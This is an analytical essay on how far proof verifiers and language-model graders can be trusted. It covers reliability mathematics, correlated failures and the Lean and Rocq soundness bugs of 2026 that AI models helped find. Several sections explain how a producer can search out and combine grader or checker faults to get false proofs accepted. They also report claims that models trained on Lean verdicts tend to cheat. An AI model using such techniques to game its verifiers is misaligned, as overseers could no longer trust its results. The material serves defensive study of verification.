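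The main theorem could not have excluded either fault because it covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can supply a file that no compression program made. The theorem would also hold for a program that "compressed" data by copying it unchanged. The theorems about the compression format exclude such a program, but they do not cover the file reader or the runtime.

The result for the verified code is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for the proofs than 105 million runs might seem to provide. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, many of which Lean prevents even in programs without theorems. They did not mainly test whether the data came back intact, which is what the theorem guarantees. The runs were also variations on 359 starting files, so they were not independent cases.

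### Down to the hardware

A proof can exclude hardware faults that come from mistakes in the design. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor divided certain numbers wrongly because entries were missing from a table in the chip. An attempt to prove the circuit correct could have exposed the omission. No proof can rule out a manufacturing defect or a stray particle that changes a bit in memory, so people have to estimate the rate of such faults from experience.

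*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) shows how far the layer-by-layer approach can now go. In five weeks, AI agents directed by Hickey built a chain from application code, through a compiler, to a processor design that he submitted for manufacture. Lean's kernel checked the first link to the hardware, from the specification to the design files the agents generated from it. Other programs checked the later links by testing whether two descriptions of a circuit were equivalent, because no public tool could translate arbitrary hardware designs into Lean.

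The proofs covered only part of the chip. By Hickey's own count, 288 of the 902 flip-flops in the design he first submitted, each storing one bit, came from files that Lean had checked. The other 614 came from designs that AI agents had written in an ordinary hardware language. His method also lets a proof leave out semiconductor physics and state it as an assumption. The case supports both sides of the 1988 dispute, because one person can now narrow the gap much faster than expert teams once could, but a physical assumption remains, as Fetzer said it would.

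### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three formally verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each system runs a service on several computers, using a set of rules, called a protocol, that keeps their data consistent even when machines fail or messages get lost. Such protocols are hard to program correctly.

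| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A check in Chapar repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail |

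None of the bugs was in the protocols, although the team searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular. In four comparable systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger, had many more users, and were examined differently. The absence of protocol bugs is still good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

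They suggest this is because a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verification tool also has a fault that hides it, while a mistake in unverified code can survive without a second fault. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang.

The bug in the build tool is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a verifier. The tool read the prover's output, found a line reporting no errors, and stopped before reaching the line that reported a crash. When the prover crashed, the tool would therefore approve any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because the IronFleet package included the wrong version of some supporting files. Nothing was wrong with the prover's reasoning. Similarly, one of Philipp's altered checkers reasoned soundly but had faulty code for printing its verdict.

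The other specification bug led to a disagreement about what the specification should have been. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that the server could carry out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their specification had never guaranteed that a request would run only once. To a user who expects a bank transfer to happen only once, it doesn't matter whether this counts as a bug or a misunderstanding.

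### The questions that remain

A design argument replaces the question of whether a verdict is right with several smaller questions, only some of which can be settled by proof.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does every step follow from the rules? | A kernel, if it has no relevant fault of its own |
| Does the formal statement mean what the user wants to know? | People reading it, with help from test cases and AI audits |
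| Does the machine code match the source code? | A verified compiler, or Wheeler's test |
| Do the runtime, file readers and build tools behave as the proof assumes? | Testing, or further proofs |
| Does the physical machine behave like its model? | Experience with the hardware |

Testing is more effective when testers can concentrate on the parts without proofs. The interface code where Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs was usually a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. They wrote tests for those parts alone, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

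A design argument works only if its list of questions is complete, and no proof shows that it is. IronFleet's developers proved a difficult protocol correct, but a fault in how one program read another's output could still have made the whole proof worthless. Fonseca and colleagues found that fault only because the prover happened to crash.

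## Combining design with record, and one verifier with another

Running a system can expose a fault that its design argument missed, as the prover's crash did for IronFleet. Design and record can fill each other's gaps, but engineers have often treated them as competing approaches. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, describe two extreme positions on critical software. Supporters of the "statistical" position accept only claims backed by realistic testing or use, while supporters of the "perfectionist" position want evidence that the software has no faults. Engineers can combine both kinds of evidence in one calculation by using the probability that the software has no faults.

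### The probability of perfection

A verifier is perfect if the running program would never make a false acceptance, however long people used it. Nobody can be sure that a verifier is perfect, even after a careful proof, but people can assign a probability to it. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same job and checked with the same care. The probability of perfection is the share of those programs that have no faults.

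Since a perfect verifier never accepts a wrong candidate,

chance of accepting a wrong candidate = probability that the verifier is imperfect × its false acceptance rate if it is imperfect

Rushby applies the same formula to nuclear protection systems, where engineers run expensive tests to show that the software fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. If other evidence made them 90% confident that the software was perfect, they would only have to show that the software, if imperfect, would fail on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000.

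The formula also helps explain why aviation guidelines require more work on software that must fail less often, even though no one knows how to convert that work into a failure rate. The guidelines set 26 objectives, such as documenting requirements and reviewing code, for software that may fail once in 1,000 hours, and 71 for software that may fail only once in a billion hours. According to Rushby, the extra work gives people more confidence that the software is perfect, rather than making it "more perfect".

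### What clean cases add

A perfect verifier is certain to reject n wrong candidates in a row. If an imperfect one has a false acceptance rate of q and the cases are independent, it does so with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule,

odds of perfection afterwards = odds of perfection beforehand ÷ (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose an assessor has studied a verifier's design and gives the verifier a 50% chance of being perfect. The verifier then rejects 3,000 wrong candidates without a mistake.

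| False acceptance rate if imperfect | Chance of 3,000 clean cases if imperfect | Probability of perfection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 50.1% |

Clean cases are evidence only against faults that would probably have shown up in them. If the only likely fault is one that appears once in a million cases, the record adds almost nothing, and the assessor's confidence that the verifier is perfect still comes from the design. Raising that confidence to 95% would take about 3 million clean cases.

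Such a rare fault hardly matters for the next verdict, but the assessor should expect a 32% chance of at least one false acceptance over a million more wrong candidates.

The result depends heavily on the failure rate the assessor assumes for an imperfect verifier. If she treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 3,000 clean cases raise the probability of perfection from 50% to 99.97%. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that this assumption only looks cautious. It implies that an imperfect verifier would probably fail early, so even a short clean run seems to rule out imperfection.

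They instead ask the assessor only for the probability that the verifier is perfect, and assume that an imperfect verifier has whichever failure rate gives the worst prediction. This is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. With a 50% prior on perfection and 3,000 clean cases, the worst rate for predicting the next 3,000 is about 1 in 3,400. Even under that assumption, the next 3,000 have an 83% chance of being clean. In Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, which gave no weight to perfection, a clean run had only a 50% chance of doubling in length.

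Over longer periods, the worst-case prediction falls back towards 50% but never below it, because a perfect verifier never fails. No finite record can provide such a minimum unless the assessor gives perfection some probability beforehand.

A single false acceptance reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is right, since people who find a design fault in a critical product usually stop using it until it is repaired. The repaired version is a new product and needs a new prior.

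An assessor can base that prior on earlier products of the same process, or on an estimate of how many faults the proofs and inspections usually catch. But she can know only that no faults have been found in the earlier products. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating those products as having a failure rate close to zero, which can still support useful predictions. Adams observes that nearly all proof assistants have had a logical fault in some earlier version, which is a reason to start with a low prior for them.

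### Doubt about the reasoning and doubt about the world

Rushby divides doubts about a safety argument into two kinds. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Epistemic doubt is about whether the premises are true and complete, which depends on what people know about the system and its surroundings. He illustrates this with a version of the ontological argument for God's existence, which he checked with a proof assistant. The proof is formally correct, so a reader who rejects the conclusion has to look for a fault in the premises or in what the formal conclusion means.

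Software can follow its requirements exactly and still fail because the requirements are wrong. In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because they ran out of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The system gave control of the pumps to whichever of two computers seemed healthier, but that computer could not send commands. Rushby calls this software correct but imperfect. In 2013 he wrote that all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft had begun with faulty or mismatched requirements.

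Formal proof can remove most logic doubt if the proof tools are sound, so Rushby thinks people should concentrate on epistemic doubt. Designers can also exchange some epistemic doubt for logic doubt. For example, a checker that tests whether its input file is well formed depends on fewer assumptions than one that assumes it is. The extra code adds logic doubt, but people can prove that code correct.

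A record of real use tests the reasoning and the premises together, including premises nobody thought to write down. This works only if people score the verdicts against what they wanted to know. Scoring 3,000 proofs against the formal statements alone doesn't show whether those statements were right.

### Two verifiers, one of them possibly perfect

Another way to combine the two grounds is to use one verifier with a measured error rate and another with a good chance of being perfect. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim that they are free of faults, so the system only needed a demonstrated failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system backs it up, and either system can shut down the reactor.

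The equivalent for verifiers is to accept a candidate only if both verifiers accept it. Call the one with the measured error rate A and the possibly perfect one B. For example, A could be a language-model grader and B a proof checker. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, proved a result that, in these terms, says

chance that both accept a wrong candidate ≤ A's false acceptance rate × probability that B is imperfect

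The proof is short:

1. If B is perfect, it rejects every wrong candidate. The pair can therefore make a false acceptance only if B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it accepts every wrong candidate that A accepts. The pair then makes a false acceptance exactly when A does and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about the whole program, and it does not vary from one candidate to the next. It therefore reveals nothing about whether A will err on a randomly chosen candidate, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

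Step 3 would not work if it used an ordinary error rate for B instead of a probability of imperfection, because an error by A suggests that the candidate is difficult, which makes an error by B more likely too.

The result has three main conditions:

- Candidates arrive at random from the same mix that people used to measure A's error rate.
- If B is perfect, it never fails in any way that matters. A valid proof that B meets its specification is not enough, because the specification may be wrong.
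- The assessor's doubts about A are independent of her doubts about B.

The last condition often fails. An assessor who sees A make a mistake may wonder whether anyone understood the requirements, and so begin to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that the two share a fault, and they assume that such a fault makes both fail every time. The chance that both fail is then at most about

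C + A's failure rate × probability that B is imperfect

They consider it plausible for a well-designed safety system to have a C of 1 in 100,000, a failure rate for A of 1 in 1,000, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect. The bound is then 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000. Half of this comes from C, so improving A or B could at most halve it.

In formal mathematics, C is likely to be much larger. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote Lean statements for problems with one right answer, at least 1.8% were wrong. If a grader and a proof checker both relied on statements with that error rate, the bound would rise from 0.002% to about 1.8%, however good the two verifiers were. Giving the grader the original problem in English would help, because only the checker would then depend on the Lean translation.

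Littlewood and Rushby also describe a method for assessors who cannot separate their doubts about A from their doubts about B. They can "multiply the claims and add the doubts", as Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo put it. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is also below 1 in 10,000. She can then be 85% confident that the pair's failure rate is below 1 in 100 million. If the remaining 15% doubt turns out to be justified, the method puts no limit on the failure rate.

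Sometimes nobody can defend the claim that B has no faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore study a "quasi-perfect" B in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

Two verifiers can also reject more correct candidates than one, because a rejection by either is enough. If the grader rejects 5% of correct proofs and the checker rejects 3%, the pair may reject up to 8%.

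### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Often there is no good reason to think either verifier is perfect. If two verifiers each accept 1 wrong candidate in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1 wrong candidate in a million. If their errors are not independent, both could accept as many as 1 in 1,000, which is no better than using one verifier.

Engineers have studied this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program and the system uses the output that most versions produce. The method stayed rare because writing a program several times was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are now experimenting with multiple versions because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

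The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

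Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests. They checked the answers against those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 126. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 tests in total, so if the two programs' failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

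Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, and rounding made the results wrong in borderline cases. More than one forgot that the angle formed by three points on a straight line can be either zero or 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in at least two programs.

The experiment used students and one fairly small problem, so the tenfold excess of shared failures may not apply elsewhere. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it was useless. On Littlewood and Rushby's interpretation, the results show that extra versions can help considerably on average, but don't show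 how much they help in any particular system.

Shared errors are harder to notice with verifiers than with most other programs. Two programs that miscalculate the same number may give different wrong answers, but two verifiers that fail on the same wrong candidate always agree, because both accept it.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that people might write to a specification. An input's difficulty is the share of those programs that would fail on it. If two people write programs separately, the chance that both fail on an input of difficulty d is d². Averaging over all inputs gives

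chance that both fail = p² + variance of the difficulty

Here p is the average failure rate of one program, so p² is the probability that two programs both fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that 99% of wrong proofs contain obvious mistakes that every verifier catches. The other 1% contain subtle mistakes, and each verifier has a 10% chance of accepting such a proof. The table shows how often all the verifiers accept a wrong proof.

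| Number of verifiers | If errors were independent | With 1% subtle proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |

Each additional verifier reduces the error rate by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000, because a wrong proof that one verifier has accepted must be subtle, and the next verifier has a 10% chance of accepting it too.

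Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical example of majority voting in which each program failed on about 1 input in 5,000 and the combined failure rate had to be below 1 in a billion. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough, but with the spread of difficulty Eckhardt and Lee assumed, they would need 17.

Majority voting can even be less reliable than a single judge. If 60% of possible judges would miss a certain mistake, one randomly chosen judge has a 60% chance of missing it, while a majority of three has a 65% chance. The chance approaches 100% as more judges are added. Accepting a candidate only when every judge accepts it avoids this problem but leads to more false rejections.

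Using different methods may help more than using more verifiers of the same kind. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and found that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. For instance, a language-model grader may overlook a change of definition in a long proof, but length does not affect how a proof checker examines each step. If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for another, the two can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent.

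Testers can measure how often both verifiers fail together by giving them the same wrong candidates and counting how many both accept. Showing that this rate is very low takes too long, because a pair needs as many test cases as a single verifier to support the same bound. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require.

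### Chance inputs and chosen inputs

The discussion so far has assumed that candidates arrive by chance. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a program that fails only on certain inputs never fails if it receives none of them and always fails if it receives only them. A producer that can choose the inputs can therefore trigger a very rare fault every time.

Suppose one language-model grader accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and another accepts any answer in a certain layout. The phrase and the layout each appear in 1 in 1,000 wrong answers, independently of each other, and neither grader has any other faults.

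| What the producer knows | Chance that both graders accept its wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Neither fault | 1 in a million |
| One fault | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both faults | 100% |

A producer that has learned to exploit both faults will write the phrase in the right layout. Because the faults are independent, the two features rarely occur together by accident, but that is the only protection independence gives.

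Finding both faults may not be hard either. If the producer sees each grader's verdict, it can search for the faults one at a time, and it needs about 1,000 random tries to find each. If it learns only whether both graders accepted, it needs about a million tries to find both. Reporting only the joint verdict can therefore make the search much harder.

Two verifiers can have faults that no single answer triggers together. For example, if only answers under 100 words fool one grader and only answers over 1,000 words fool another, no answer can fool both. When inputs arrive by chance, the risk depends on how often a candidate triggers both faults, but a producer that can search needs only one such candidate to exist.

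Combining a fault in one verifier with a fault in another is usually harder when both are proof checkers, because a checker rejects the whole proof if it finds one bad step. A bad step that one checker accepts will normally make the other reject the proof. The producer needs a step that both checkers wrongly accept, or a way to stop one from examining the bad step that the other accepts. Even so, one bad proof got past two Lean checkers in 2026.

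Error rates do multiply against a hostile producer if the errors come from random choices the verifiers make after receiving the candidate. Two separate runs of Freivalds's check, for example, have at most a 25% chance of both accepting a wrong matrix product.

Littlewood and Rushby's result also keeps some of its value. If the producer can always fool A, then A's false acceptance rate on the producer's candidates is 100%, and the bound becomes the probability that B is imperfect, plus C for shared faults. In the worked example, that is about 1% instead of 2 in 100,000. This 1% covers the producer's whole search, however many candidates it tries, because a perfect B would reject every wrong one.

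A clean record on random inputs may do little to reduce that 1%. In the earlier example, 3,000 clean cases left an assessor about 50% confident that a verifier was perfect, because the fault she feared would affect only 1 wrong candidate in a million.

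## The Lean and Rocq failures of 2026

A fault that affects one wrong proof in a million is very hard to find by chance, but in 2026 people began using AI models to search for such faults in proof assistants. Some Lean users had expected this. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's forum in December 2025 that AI might make a false proof look believable, perhaps even by exploiting a real soundness bug. Such tricks had been rare until then. He thought comparator, the tool meant to stop them, was still in beta at best.

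By the following summer, a lot depended on Lean. A June presentation by Lean (2026) listed six mathematicians engaged with it who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) called it the most widely used proof assistant.

### Nine false proofs in March

In March 2026, a researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack several proof checkers and found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, two in Nanoda and none in Lean's own kernel. Nanoda is a separate checker for Lean proofs, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Since a contradiction proves everything, any one of the nine faults would have let a dishonest producer prove any statement in the affected checker. Finding no faults in Lean's kernel was weak evidence that it was sound, because only one person had searched, using one model.

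Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, defended it that month by pointing to both its design and its track record. He argued that the kernel was small and that some independent kernel had caught every known bug.

One weakness of the argument from the track record is that a fault shared by all the checkers would probably stay off the list of known bugs, because their verdicts would agree. Someone might still find it by reading the code or noticing a false theorem, but the list will tend to contain the bugs that independent checkers are good at catching.

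De Moura's claim was also only about individual bugs. Even if no bug is in every checker, every checker may still accept the same false proof, because a single proof can exploit several bugs. In July somebody published a false proof that two checkers accepted.

### Two kernel bugs in a week

On 22 July, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release note for 4.32.1 (2026), a malicious metaprogram (a program that runs inside Lean and writes definitions or proofs) could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already have subverted proof checking by cruder means. The bug did not affect Comparator.

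Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. Kumar's proof contained no gaps marked "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of Nanoda accepted it.

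Kumar had helped create Candle, the verified version of HOL Light. He had found the kernel bug himself and used it in the proof. Lean's developers explained what happened in a postmortem, which skybrian excerpted on the discussion site Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21 July | Developers fix a bug in Nanoda that Jeremy Chen had reported |
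| 22 July | Lean 4.32.1 fixes the bug that Hulin found |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the Collatz "disproof" |
| 28 July | Kiran Gopinathan reports the kernel bug, the developers propose a fix within an hour, and they release Lean 4.32.2 |

Gopinathan traced the false proof to the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction. The second bug was more serious than Hulin's because, according to Lean's release note for 4.32.2 (2026), it let false proofs past even comparator. Anyone who followed the strictest procedure Lean's developers recommended could have accepted a false theorem unless they also used a current version of Nanoda.

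The fraud was easy to suspect because the supposed theorem disproved a famous conjecture. Such a result attracts experts at once, and people who examined this one could see that the proof was fraudulent. A false proof of a minor lemma that everyone expected to be true would have received much less attention, so the quick discovery is weak evidence that people would catch other false proofs as quickly.

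### Why both checkers accepted the proof

Lean's kernel and Nanoda had different faults. When processing certain complicated type definitions, Lean's kernel dropped one part without checking it. Nanoda checked that part, but it failed to check the name of a type in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old Nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel dropped. Only Nanoda checked the bad step, so using two checkers gave no extra protection against it.

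The release note and the postmortem contradict DeMillo and Lipton's claim that "shared architectural blind spots" caused Nanoda's failure. Both describe the bugs in the kernel and Nanoda as unrelated, and the release note states that Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. A copy of Nanoda with the earlier repair would have rejected Kumar's proof.

DeMillo and Lipton's description fits Lean4Lean better. It had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the kernel's. Carneiro's unfinished proof also had its largest gap in inductive types, so readers of his account already knew that this part of the design had the least support.

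There is also slight evidence that Lean's kernel and Nanoda shared a weakness. In August, Lean's developers made their kernel check names more strictly in the kind of expression that had caused Nanoda's fault. They listed the change as extra protection, not as a fix for a soundness bug.

The two unrelated bugs came to light within about a week. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report on Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair to Lean's kernel, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had only recently become available.

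If either of the last two explanations is right, the discoveries were connected even though the faults were not. When someone relies on two checkers and hasn't updated one of them, an attacker can use the published report of a repaired bug to fool the outdated checker, and then needs only one new bug in the other. According to the postmortem, independent checking still works, provided that people use current versions of both programs.

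### More faults in August and September

In a security notice dated 2 August, Openwall (2026) quoted de Moura's prediction that bugs like those in July were "going to keep happening" because AI models are so good at exploiting soundness bugs. Openwall compared the danger to a software supply-chain attack, since a project could receive a false result through a malicious dependency.

Lean's release notes for 4.33.0, dated 10 August 2026, list twelve changes to strengthen the kernel and the parts around it, including the two July repairs.

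| Kind of change | Number |
|---|---|
| Repair of a soundness bug that could also get a false proof past comparator | 2 |
| Repair of a soundness bug that did not affect comparator | 3 |
| Repair of a possible soundness bug that did not affect comparator | 1 |
| Other corrections and extra checks | 6 |

The Collatz bug was only one of the two bugs in the first row, so the developers had found another way past comparator within two weeks. They note that also running an external checker such as Nanoda protects against bugs of this kind.

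Later changes included a stricter rule for inductive types, added because the kernel's checks could miss some uses of a type. Lean (2026) describes the rule in its notes for a preview of the next version, dated 21 August.

The next false proof relied on a fault in a low-level function for extracting part of a piece of text, not on a kernel bug. On 9 September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a very short "proof" of the theorem, which took Andrew Wiles years to prove, with Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue check marks beside it. The security company had found the fault while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A proof that the kernel's rules are sound would not have ruled it out.

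DeMillo and Lipton attribute the phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs" to the mathematician Terence Tao. They also quote, and rightly reject, a promise on Lean's home page that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". Each repair closed a known way to prove a false theorem, but users had little reason to think that the latest repair was the last one needed. Someone who had given Lean's kernel a 50% chance of being perfect in June should have given the August version a lower chance, because the same development process had just been found to have left several soundness bugs.

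Updating may also take work, because version 4.33.0 changed some of Lean's default behaviour. The developers warned that projects might have to adapt existing proofs, so maintainers of large projects have a reason to delay the update even though it protects them.

### What happened to existing theorems

These bugs are not known to have invalidated any accepted mathematical theorem. The way the Collatz bug worked helps explain why. When a user writes a definition in the normal way, other parts of Lean check it and catch the bad expression before it reaches the kernel. The bug can be triggered only by using a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel. An honest mathematician would be very unlikely to do this by accident with a definition that triggers the bug.

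The July bugs therefore did little harm to Lean's record on honest work, but they showed that this record was a poor guide to how well Lean would perform against a producer that searched for its faults.

DeMillo and Lipton fear a "Single Point of Collapse". Mathematicians build new theorems on ones that a machine has already checked, so one false result in a shared library could let people prove anything. Their reasoning is right, but a kernel bug puts a false theorem in the library only if some proof there has exploited it.

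After a repair, people can test for this by rechecking the whole library with the corrected kernel, which would reject any proof that relied on the bug. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests Lean proof checkers, did this with Mathlib. In its results of 28 November 2026, version 4.35.0 of Lean's official kernel and 24 other checkers accepted all of Mathlib. This is good evidence that Mathlib does not depend on any of the repaired bugs. Mathlib could still contain a false theorem because of undiscovered bugs, but only if all 25 checkers wrongly accepted its proof.

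### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he was not gloating over the Collatz "disproof", since Isabelle had also had soundness bugs and someone might find a monstrous new one the next day.

He questions how much the kernels of Lean and similar systems do. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types and for evaluating recursive functions (functions that call themselves). Isabelle and HOL Light build both from simpler logical principles in code outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't create a false theorem.

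The bugs of 2026 support Paulson's argument. The Collatz bug was in the rules for inductive types, and so were three more of the twelve changes in the August release. A kernel without those rules could not have had those faults. A verified kernel such as Candle's gives more assurance, because its proof covers the rules that remain.

Leaving so much out of the kernel means that somebody has to construct each feature from simple principles, which is hard. It also slows calculations, because the kernel must check every small step. Many people who use Lean or Rocq want to run their definitions as programs, and built-in rules make this easier. Breitner has begun work on a compromise that leaves Lean's language as it is but translates inductive types into simpler definitions, which a checker with simpler rules could then examine.

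### Thirty-six checkers

Lean's developers mainly responded by promising more hardening, testing and independent checkers. By 28 November, the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, written in languages as varied as Haskell, Fortran, COBOL and TeX, and had tested them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones.

| Result on the 97 invalid proofs | Number of checkers |
|---|---|
| Rejected all of them | 15 |
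| Accepted none, but declined, crashed or ran out of time on some | 12 |
| Accepted at least one | 9 |

Lean's official kernel, Nanoda and Lean4Lean are all in the top row. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the tests are public, so developers can repair their checkers until they pass.

The nine checkers in the bottom row made 29 false acceptances in total, six of them on the same proof. If the errors had been spread at random over the 97 proofs, six on any one proof would have been very unlikely. As with the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, some cases are hard for several checkers at once. One of the nine, metalean-fast, also accepted a test called "nested-unused-param", whose name matches the Collatz bug.

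The checkers are also less independent than their number suggests. The names metalean-slow and metalean-fast suggest a common origin, as do nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, and these four checkers account for four of the six errors on that proof. Some developers advertise their independence. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, for example, describes that program as written from scratch and "Not a nanoda fork", meaning it did not start as a copy of Nanoda's code.

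Using several checkers takes little processor time. The official kernel checks Mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time, Nanoda in 16, and the fastest checker in about one. But a user who requires every checker to agree will sometimes reject valid proofs. Lean4Lean wrongly rejected seven of the 150 valid proofs, including a large development on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations that 27 other checkers accepted.

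### A bet on the next false proof

In September, a researcher in formal methods and an experienced Lean programmer bet $256, for charity, on whether experts would be fooled within a year. The researcher wins if someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these conditions:

- It claims a significant result and passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
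- They still take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed.

Both expect AI to find more soundness bugs, but they disagree mainly about how easily people could miss a false proof. The researcher argues that AI companies have a strong incentive to train models on Lean proofs, because Lean's verdicts are exact, and that such training tends to produce models that cheat. A model could also hide a small trick in an enormous amount of code.

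The programmer replies that a trick that fools the kernel will probably look odd when examined another way. Comparator exports a proof as a file that cannot run code, so experts can study it safely. In the Collatz case, writing the bad definition as ordinary Lean source would have produced an error before the definition reached the kernel. A program could apply the same test to every definition in a suspect proof.

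The Collatz case slightly favours the programmer. Three days passed before Gopinathan reported the bug, but readers could tell the proof was illegitimate without finding it. Kumar also chose a theorem certain to arouse suspicion, and a model trying to avoid detection could choose a more believable one.

The researcher can also win without a kernel bug, because a subtly misstated theorem counts as a flaw. This may be the more likely route, since even the carefully reviewed Lean statements by Browning and colleagues contained mistakes. The programmer admits that he thought less about this possibility than about the others.

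There is some evidence against relying on language models to help experts inspect long proofs. DeMillo and Lipton cite a May 2026 report by Juliet Meza, published by the AI safety organisation Apart Research, on attacks that got unverified code and false axioms past Lean's auditing commands. According to the report's title, language models that reviewed the proofs mostly missed the attacks.

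## What the person relying on a verifier needs to know

A mathematician can use Lean every day without having heard of comparator, Nanoda or the repairs of 2026. Suppose Lean is sound on the proofs she gives it. Then there are good grounds for trusting it, which some of its developers could explain but she could not. Philosophers disagree about whether she needs to be able to explain them.

### The four-colour theorem

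The dispute goes back to the first famous theorem proved with a computer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough for any map, a conjecture Kempe thought he had proved in 1879. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map. The calculation was too long for anyone to check by hand, and every known proof of the theorem still needs a computer.

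In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians knew the four-color theorem was true, but that their knowledge was partly empirical because Appel and Haken's proof relied on a computer. People who read a traditional proof can see for themselves why the theorem is true. Anyone who accepted Appel and Haken's proof needed an additional premise, that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Tymoczko thought people could learn this only from experience, as with any scientific equipment. On this view, the user of a verifier needs evidence that it is reliable, because its reliability is one of the premises of her argument.

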